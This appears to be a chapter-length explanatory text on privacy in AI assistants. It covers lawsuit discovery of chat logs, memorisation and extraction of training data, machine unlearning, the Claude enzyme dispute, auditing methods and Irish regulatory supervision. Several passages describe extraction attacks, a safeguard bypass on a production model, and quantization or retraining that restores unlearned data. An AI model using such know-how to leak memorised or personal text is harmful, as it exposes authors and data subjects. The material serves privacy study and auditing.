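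The court relied on three safeguards, which were the smaller number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and an order limiting how the parties may use the logs. The smaller number substantially reduces most people's exposure. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and drew the sample at random, someone with 1,000 conversations would on average have one in it. Removing identifying details is a weak safeguard for long or distinctive chats, because language models can easily re-identify people in masked interviews. The order limiting use depends on lawyers and experts obeying it.

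Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that Judge Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. On 9 July the publishers asked for sanctions. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, quote their claim that the company "chose obstruction". In the motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, also reports an allegation that OpenAI had built an internal database of about 78 million de-identified conversations before the lawsuit began. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about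 the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order on the 20 million conversations.

If the database exists as described, it matters to users regardless of its importance for copyright. If a user asked to delete a chat after OpenAI had removed the account numbers, the chat might have remained in the copy.

### How models memorise text

A trained model may still reproduce parts of its training data after developers delete the data. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in the data, and when the tester supplies a longer opening.

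A single attempt can miss a memorised passage, because models choose words partly at random. If p is the chance of producing the passage in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage each time it is prompted, one test will usually miss it, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of extracting it. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the probabilities directly in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. When prompted with text from the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens for 42% of the book.

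Commercial models with safeguards can also leak long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 76.8% of the same book almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without bypassing their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after they bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced only 4.0% before it refused to continue. All four models have since had successors. The figures also provide little evidence about whether a model would leak a message that occurs once, because a famous novel appears on the web many times.

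In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 3 billion weights could then hold about 10.8 billion bits, or 1.35 GB. If it were trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would have about a thousandth of a bit per token, far too little to store an average message. But models don't spread this capacity evenly across their training data. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted a person's contact details from GPT-2, although they appeared in only one training document.

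Small private datasets carry more risk. Suppose the assistant's maker fine-tunes the same model on 10,000 messages of 20 tokens each. The model has far more capacity than it needs to store all 200,000 tokens, and it may memorise them if the training repeats them often enough. Training with differential privacy limits this memorisation.

The maker can measure the risk by planting invented secrets, known as canaries, in its training data. One might be "the locker code is" followed by a random six-digit number. After training, the maker ranks all million possible codes by how probable the model finds them and calculates:

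exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

If the true code comes fourth, the exposure is 19.9 − 2 = 17.9 bits. A model that had never seen the code would rank it fourth or higher only four times in a million, so this result is good evidence that the model memorises text like the canary. A real message may be easier or harder to memorise.

### Whether a model contains personal data

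If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself, and someone could ask for erasure from it. In *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, a developer has to show that two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. As with other data, the EDPB considers the means reasonably likely to be used.

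Regulators can look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether it trained the model in a way that limits memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks. If the training was unlawful, regulators can order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model. But the EDPB accepted that if an unlawfully trained model is anonymous by the time it is used, the GDPR would not apply to that use. Critics could fairly call this a way to launder unlawfully collected data, though the developer would still be liable for the training.

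Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores no personal data. The commissioner reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns it into numerical relationships between them, and that neither a token such as "Thurs" nor a weight refers to anybody. People's rights would then apply to what users type in and what the product outputs, but nobody could demand erasure from the weights. The commissioner also argued that extracting training data can take disproportionate effort, and that a model's correct statement about a person may be a coincidence.

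This is accurate for the average message, of which a model retains almost nothing, but not for memorised text. A compressed file contains no readable sentences either, but anyone with the right software can recover them. In November 2025, a Munich court took this view in a copyright case against OpenAI, deciding that song lyrics a model could reproduce were present in the model as copies. A week earlier, London's High Court had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training pictures. Neither court was applying the GDPR, and the two models behaved differently. The EDPB's test is more useful to the assistant's maker because the maker can answer it with experiments.

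### Retraining, sharding and approximate unlearning

The surest way to remove a message's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that message. This might take an hour for the small model that flags requests, but it is rarely affordable for a large model. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich put the original training of Llama 2 7B at 184,000 hours of processor time. At $3 an hour, each repetition would cost $552,000.

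Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed an exact method in *Machine Unlearning* that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines their outputs by vote. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's data.

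Suppose full training costs $1,000 and the maker uses ten equal shards. Removing one message then costs $100. The maker can save more by dividing each shard into ten slices, training on them in order and storing the model after each one. To remove a message from the seventh slice, it returns to the version saved after the sixth and retrains from there. If training uses each slice once, the average cost of a removal falls to $55.

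The savings shrink when requests arrive together. If k requests fall on ten shards at random, the expected number to retrain is 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ):

| Requests in one batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | $100 |
| 5 | 4.1 | $410 |
| 10 | 6.5 | $651 |
| 20 | 8.8 | $878 |
| 50 | 9.9 | $995 |

By the same arithmetic, the maker should assign shards by user. If it kept 50 of Dan's messages in one shard, his deletion request would affect only that shard, whereas scattering them at random would mean the request affected almost every shard. But Priya may have written to several users, so her messages could still be in several shards.

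Sharding also makes the product less accurate and increases the computation and storage it needs. On the learning curve given earlier for the message-flagging model, training on 1,000 messages instead of 10,000 raises the error from 8.5% to 9.6%, although voting among ten models should recover some of the difference. Every request has to run through all ten models, which is tolerable if each shard trains only a 20 MB add-on to a shared public model, but not feasible if each needs its own 1.5 GB model on a phone. In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues, sharding made deletion 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image task.

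Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. The simplest reverses the usual training step:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the error on the unwanted example

This makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, but too many training steps can ruin its other answers. Developers therefore also train it on text they want it to remember. Eldan and Russinovich instead trained a model on a version of the Harry Potter books with generic words in place of distinctive ones. This took about one hour of processor time, compared with about 184,000 hours for retraining. That difference would make approximate unlearning the obvious choice if it reliably removed the information.

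### When the removed knowledge returns

Attempts to make a trained model forget data often fail to remove the knowledge. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that had been made to forget particular texts while preserving their general abilities. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After the researchers compressed them to 4 bits per weight, the figure rose to 83%.

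Rounding explains the result. With the scale of 0.02 from the earlier example, weights of 0.137 before unlearning and 0.132 afterwards both round to 0.14, so the compressed model has the same weight as it would without unlearning. The assistant's maker would therefore have to test the compressed version that runs on phones as well as the one its engineers corrected.

Further training can also restore unlearned knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger used unlearning methods on a set of unrelated facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the rest. Because the remaining facts could not be inferred from the retrained ones, the information must still have been in the weights.

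Both tests require access to the weights, so a provider that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent users from compressing or retraining it. It can also filter the output. These measures are a reasonable defence against curious users, but they don't protect the information if the model is stolen, and the provider itself still has it.

Newer unlearning methods remove information more reliably. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that copies an unlearned model, adds noise to the copy's weights, and then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The copy learns the behaviour without inheriting most of the knowledge still hidden in the unlearned model. It resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, but needed 60% to 80% as much computing. The experiments removed whole subjects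 or skills, so they don't show how well the method would erase one message from one person.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* that someone who can query a model both before and after unlearning may be able to tell whose data was removed. If the maker updated its model the day after Priya complained, an attacker would know which two versions to compare. Handling requests in monthly batches would make this harder and require less retraining.

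### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that AI agents had found a new enzyme system in DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist associated with the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic might have used those findings to train later models.

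Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said he couldn't tell whether Claude had drawn on his unpublished work. He also said that Claude had been able to read parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions. Claude may therefore have received text written by colleagues who never opened it.

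According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic denied the suggestion, stating that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with the 2025 terms, which let Anthropic train on the chats of consenting users. The company may have meant only the model used in the search, or it may not have exercised its right to train on those chats. Either would make the statement true, but the quotation doesn't make clear which applies.

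The overlap has ordinary explanations. Other biologists already knew of these enzymes, and anyone searching the same DNA databases could notice the same repeats. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's technical report also describes a second phase of the work in which its scientists directed the analysis. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that anything passed from Mestre's chats into the model.

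An outsider could check some of this. Mestre can look up which type of account his team used, what its training setting was, and when the team discussed the repeats. If the team used a commercial account, or had those conversations before the new terms and never resumed them, Anthropic's own rules would have excluded the conversations from training. That would show what Anthropic had promised, but not whether it kept the promise.

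An outsider could also question Claude without web access. Mestre's team privately called the enzymes, which are reverse transcriptases, "jumbotrons". If a model trained before the dispute connected the two terms, that would be strong evidence of a leak. Failure to connect them would be only weak evidence against one, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. A better experiment would repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the team shared anything. If that model flagged the same pattern, the discovery would not have needed Mestre's data.

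The remaining checks need Anthropic's help. An independent examiner could search the training data for phrases from Mestre's chats and read the logs of the roughly 950 agents. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that training with and without a given record can produce the same model. Inspecting the weights therefore can't prove whether the chats were used, and proof has to come from records of the training process.

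Mestre asked for several controls that would have made his question easier to answer, including explicit consent instead of unclear defaults, and a clear separation between data used to answer a request and data used for training. He has stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). The assistant's maker could provide both controls with little effort by storing, with each training example, the account it came from, the date and the terms the user had accepted. It could also use these records to find which shard to retrain when Dan asks for deletion.

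## Checking that a product keeps to its design

Records of which account each training example came from help only if they are accurate, so the assistant's maker has to check them, along with its other privacy promises. It can start by documenting its data flows and assessing the risks before launch. It can then record network traffic, plant marked messages, attack the model and repeat the tests after each update.

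### Data maps and impact assessments

A data map lists each item of personal data, where it comes from, where it goes, why the company needs it and when the company deletes it. One line for the assistant might read "message text; phone to inference server; to improve a draft; deleted after the reply". Engineers should compare the map with the code, because someone who fills in the map from memory could easily forget a crash-reporting tool that copies text to another company.

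The audit toolkit published by the ICO, the UK regulator, has three controls for data minimisation in AI. The company should review whether its data is relevant at each stage before launch and confirm that it has deleted anything irrelevant. It should keep testing whether it could use less data, for example by checking whether a postcode gives the same result as a full address. It should also have a deletion schedule, with evidence that staff follow it. The toolkit notes that deleting the original data may leave the company unable to reproduce an old result.

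Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and say how it will reduce them. Irish guidance summarised by JD Supra advises companies to start as early as practical, ask the people affected for their views, and record their reasons if they decide not to do an assessment. The assistant's maker should consult people like Priya as well as people like Dan.

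A long assessment can still cover minimisation only briefly. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, has 64 pages, of which about one covers minimisation. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for EU institutions (EDPS, 2025) is more practical because it breaks minimisation into specific risks and pairs each with technical measures.

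Companies seldom publish either document, so outsiders usually have to rely on the privacy notice. Even a regulator with both documents knows only what the company planned. Sometimes the regulator also has to establish whether an assessment was required. *The Data Protection Impact Assessment takes centre stage* (Morgan, Kowalski and Burke, 2024) describes an inquiry that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened in September 2024 into whether Google had met any duty it had to assess the risks before using personal data to develop its PaLM 2 model.

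### Recording what leaves the phone

A researcher can observe an app's traffic by placing a proxy, a computer that relays data, between a test phone and the internet. The researcher installs a certificate that makes the phone accept the proxy as the real server, so the proxy can decrypt each request, record it and pass it on. Some apps accept only their own server's certificate, so the researcher has to modify them first. The assistant also encrypts requests so that only an attested server can read them. To read these requests, the researcher has to capture them inside the app before encryption.

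The researcher can learn from the size of encrypted uploads without reading their contents. Suppose the maker says that the phone summarises short conversations locally. The researcher sends the test phone a message of 100 characters, then one of 2,000, and repeats this 50 times. If the phone consistently uploads more data after the long message, it is probably sending the text or something derived from it.

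Researchers can run these tests on a large scale because they don't need the developer's help. In 2021, Trung Tin Nguyen and colleagues tested about 86,000 Android apps and found that almost 25,000 of them sent personal data to other companies without first getting consent.

It is harder to show that an app never uploads something. The app might wait until the phone is charging overnight, pad its uploads to hide their size, or behave differently in another country. The researcher should therefore record traffic for several days, from more than one account.

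Server logs can show what happened to a request after it arrived, but an outsider needs the company's permission to read them. An auditor with access can at least check whether the logs are complete. If a test phone sends 500 requests and the server records only 480 deletions, the company has to explain the other 20.

### Marked messages

A marked message contains an invented detail that exists nowhere else. If the message includes a unique web address and a stranger's computer later visits it, some person or program has read the message. If it includes a new email address that starts to receive advertising, somebody has passed the address on.

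Marked messages can also test deletion. Suppose an auditor sends 300 through ordinary accounts, deletes them and later searches the company's storage without finding any. If 1% of deletions failed, the chance of finding none would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The auditor can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But if users delete 10 million messages a year, a rate just below 1% would still leave almost 100,000 in storage. The company also must not know which accounts belong to the auditor, or it could take special care with them.

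A researcher can also send invented secrets, called canaries, through the assistant to test whether the company trains on messages. One way is to write 20 versions of a sentence, each naming a different colour for a parrot's cage, and send one chosen at random. When the company releases its next model, the researcher asks the model which of the 20 colours is right. A model that had never seen the sentence would pick the planted colour one time in 20. If the researcher does this with three unrelated sentences and the model is right each time, the probability of getting all three by chance is (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000.

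A positive result is strong evidence that the company trained on the messages, unless the sentences leaked some other way. A negative result is only weak evidence, as with Mestre's "jumbotrons", and the developer's filters may also remove odd text before training.

### Attacks on the model

Attacks on a model can also disprove a company's claims about differential privacy. In a membership inference attack, the auditor tries to tell which examples a developer used for training, often by checking which ones the model finds unusually predictable. With an epsilon of ε for each message, and ignoring the tiny probability delta, the attack can't do better than this:

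share of training messages flagged ≤ e^ε × share of other messages flagged

Suppose the auditor writes 2,000 messages and the maker trains on a random half. The attack flags 100 of the 1,000 messages in the training set and 10 of the 1,000 others. That is a ratio of 10, but the epsilon of 1 that the maker claims would allow a ratio of at most 2.7. The claim is almost certainly false, and the true epsilon is probably about 2.3 or higher.

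If the attack had flagged 20 training messages instead, the result would be consistent with the claim but would not prove it, because a better attack might succeed. Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because many providers return only text, without the probabilities that the strongest attacks use.

### Testing whether a model needs an attribute

An auditor who can query a model but not retrain it can still test whether it relies on a particular attribute. In 2021 Bashir Rastegarpanah, Krishna Gummadi and Mark Crovella proposed giving everyone the same value for the attribute and counting how many predictions change:

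change rate = predictions that differ when everyone has value c ÷ all predictions

If some value of c leaves almost every prediction as it was, the model hardly needs to know the attribute.

Suppose the assistant flags urgent messages using their text and a sender label of "work", "family" or "other". The auditor gives the same label to all 1,000 messages in a sample, trying each label in turn. Labelling every sender "family" changes 140 predictions, "work" changes 90, and "other" changes 12. The lowest change rate is 1.2%, which suggests that the maker could stop collecting the label. Testing every value on every message can take many queries, so the three researchers also designed a method that uses a limited number of queries to test the values most likely to show that an attribute is unnecessary.

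The method has several weaknesses. A changed prediction may be a correction or a mistake, so the auditor also needs to know the right answers. Attributes can also stand in for each other. The sender's name and the label might each be unnecessary when the model has the other, though it needs one of them. Finally, a high change rate doesn't prove that an attribute is necessary, because a model trained with location may rely on it heavily even if a model trained without it would work just as well.

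In 2023 Cuong Tran and Ferdinando Fioretto described a method for limiting what each person reveals to what the model needs. It requests attributes one at a time and stops when the rest are unlikely to change the prediction. In some of their tests, people could reveal as little as 10% of their information without making the model less accurate. Auditors can test language models in a similar way by deleting details from a prompt and comparing the answers, as Zhou and colleagues did in their redaction experiments.

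Two honest auditors could still disagree about the sender's label. Suppose they have the same results, and both allow a change rate of up to 2%:

| Messages | Predictions that change | Change rate |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Messages from clinics and schools | 9 of 60 | 15% |

An auditor who applies the limit to the overall rate would tell the maker to drop the label. Another who applies the limit to each group would let the maker keep the label, especially if the nine changes are urgent messages that the model misses without it. Neither auditor would be mistaken, and they would probably agree if the maker retrained the model without the label and it missed none of the nine. The maker can prevent some of these disputes by fixing the groups, the limit and the measure of success before the test.

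### Checks after an update

An audit applies only to the version the auditor tested. The maker can later update the app, or it can replace the remote model or turn on a new feature from its server without an app update. The maker should therefore keep a fixed set of test messages, run them automatically before each release, and compare where the data goes, how much is sent and the text itself with the results for the previous version. If the assistant includes an agent, each task needs several runs because agents don't make the same choices every time.

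Outsiders can archive old versions of the app and repeat the traffic tests. They can't detect most changes on a server, though attestation and a public log would reveal that its software had changed. A company that publishes an auditor's report should state which version the auditor reviewed and what the review left out. NCC Group's review of Google's service, for example, left out the phone apps.

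### Ireland's supervision of AI products

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (DPC, September 2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which companies discuss new products with DPC supervisors before launch. According to the DPC's announcement, the supervisors dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of these cases ended in recommendations.

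The work has grown quickly. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, says that AI accounts for 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that share, or about a fifth of all engagement.

The DPC lists data minimisation among the areas where it secured significant improvements, along with legal basis, transparency and the protection of children. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency problems came up in 72% of the supervisors' decisions. Companies have to inform people before processing starts, and they should not rely on notices that are hard to find or belong to features people don't use.

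The annual report for 2025, by the DPC (2026), shows what some companies changed:

| Company and product | Changes to the data or safeguards | Changes to what users see |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, training on members' data | Fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, filters for sensitive groups, better exclusion of under-18s | Clearer notices about training and opting out |
| Meta, training on public posts | Updated filters and removal of identifying details | Longer notice and an easier objection form |
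| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | None listed | Clearer warnings and privacy information |
| Etsy, customer support chatbot | None listed | A link to information, and stated retention periods |

The LinkedIn case is the best evidence that supervision can reduce the use of personal data, because the company narrowed its original plan after the DPC saw it. The changes at OpenAI and Etsy were explanations, which do not help people like Priya. In OpenAI's case, the supervisors also asked for a demonstration of how the agent worked internally. This is better than reading documents, though the company still ran the demonstration.

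The DPC also found faults in documents outside the AI industry. It reviewed supermarkets and convenience stores and found that one company's record of its data processing followed a UK template and did not properly describe its processing in Ireland. Another's privacy policy left out required information, and some companies did not hand over their records at first. Some schools asked for unnecessary data about children who had not yet been offered a place, possibly because their administration software came with a standard form. A default in one supplier's software can therefore lead many organisations to collect too much data.

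A voluntary scheme depends on companies telling the regulator about their plans accurately and early enough. The DPC also approaches companies itself, and in 2025 it made the first contact in 200 of its 352 engagements with multinational technology companies. But it has not approved LinkedIn's or Meta's AI training or found it compliant. It asked both companies to report on how well their safeguards work, so much of the later evidence also comes from the companies. Hong Kong's regulator, the PCPD, by contrast, launched its own round of checks on organisations' use of AI and announced the results in *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026).

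Voluntary engagement can fail to prevent a problem, and the regulator may then need to use its legal powers. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*, the social network X gave the DPC its impact assessment while developing the chatbot Grok. In 2024 the DPC nevertheless went to court to stop X training Grok on European users' public posts, the first time it had used this power. X agreed to suspend the training that August.

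A more recent case concerns products very like the assistant. On 4 December the DPC (2026) said that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through AI agents and similar tools, and had now committed not to. It considers such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users and a breach of the GDPR. This is one regulator's position, not a court ruling, but it makes training on Priya's message about the biopsy much harder to defend. The DPC says it will work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments. Marked messages could help it detect a broken commitment, but it would need training records to confirm that the companies had complied.

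### Whether legal duties change products

Fines under Article 25 can be large. In December 2024 the DPC fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach that exposed about 29 million Facebook accounts. It attributed €240 million of the fine to failures of data protection by design and by default. In 2023 it fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the app made children's accounts public by default.

It is less clear that these fines improved the products. The Meta decision came six years after the breach. TikTok made accounts private by default for users under 16 in January 2021, months before the DPC opened its inquiry. The prospect of a fine may have influenced that change, but so may bad publicity or pressure from other regulators.

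Many infringements don't lead to a fine. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024* describes a short-term rental platform that the DPC reprimanded but did not fine in 2024. The platform had breached the minimisation rule by requesting identity documents from someone who wanted their data erased. A reprimand may still persuade a company to drop one unnecessary request, but it is a weak deterrent if the data are valuable.

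The legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, and argued that companies often produce policies and assessments that have little effect on design. Interviews can show how this happens, but not how common it is. A review of how European organisations handle erasure requests found similar gaps between documents and practice. Forvis Mazars reports that many of the methods organisations called anonymisation were reversible, and that automatic deletion was often missing.

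The best evidence that the law has an effect concerns the GDPR as a whole. In 2024 Mert Demirer and co-authors compared European and American companies' use of cloud computing. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored about 26% less data than they would have if they had followed the American trend. The comparison can't isolate the effect of Article 25, and a company can store less while keeping its most sensitive records. But a drop of that size is hard to explain by paperwork alone.

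### The assistant's claims and the evidence for them

The maker could publish the following table with each test's results, so that readers can see which claims outsiders have checked and which depend on trust.

| Privacy claim | Evidence that would support it | Party still trusted | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations stay on the phone | Several days of traffic tests, repeated after each update | The maker of the app, between tests | Uploads grow with the length of a message |
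| The assistant collects only what it needs | A data map that matches the code, and tests that withhold each attribute | Whoever chooses the groups and the limit | Results stay the same without an attribute |
| The phone removes names before it contacts the server | Inspection of the text inside the app before encryption | The maker of the redaction software | An invented name appears in the outgoing text |
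| Administrators can't read requests on the server | Attestation, published software and an independent review | Chip makers, software approvers and data-centre operators | The phone accepts a server running unlisted software |
| The server deletes each request after replying | A search for marked messages in logs and backups | Staff who give the auditor access | A marked message turns up after the deadline |
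| The maker doesn't train on users' messages | Training records, plus marked messages | Whoever keeps the records | A new model recognises the planted sentences |
| Usage statistics have an epsilon of 1 per person | A review of the code that adds noise, and simulated attacks | The app, and the collector if it receives true answers | An attack succeeds more often than epsilon allows |
| Priya's messages get the same protection as Dan's | All of these tests, run on messages from people without the app | The maker, because Priya has no settings to check | Her messages survive in copies that Dan can't delete |
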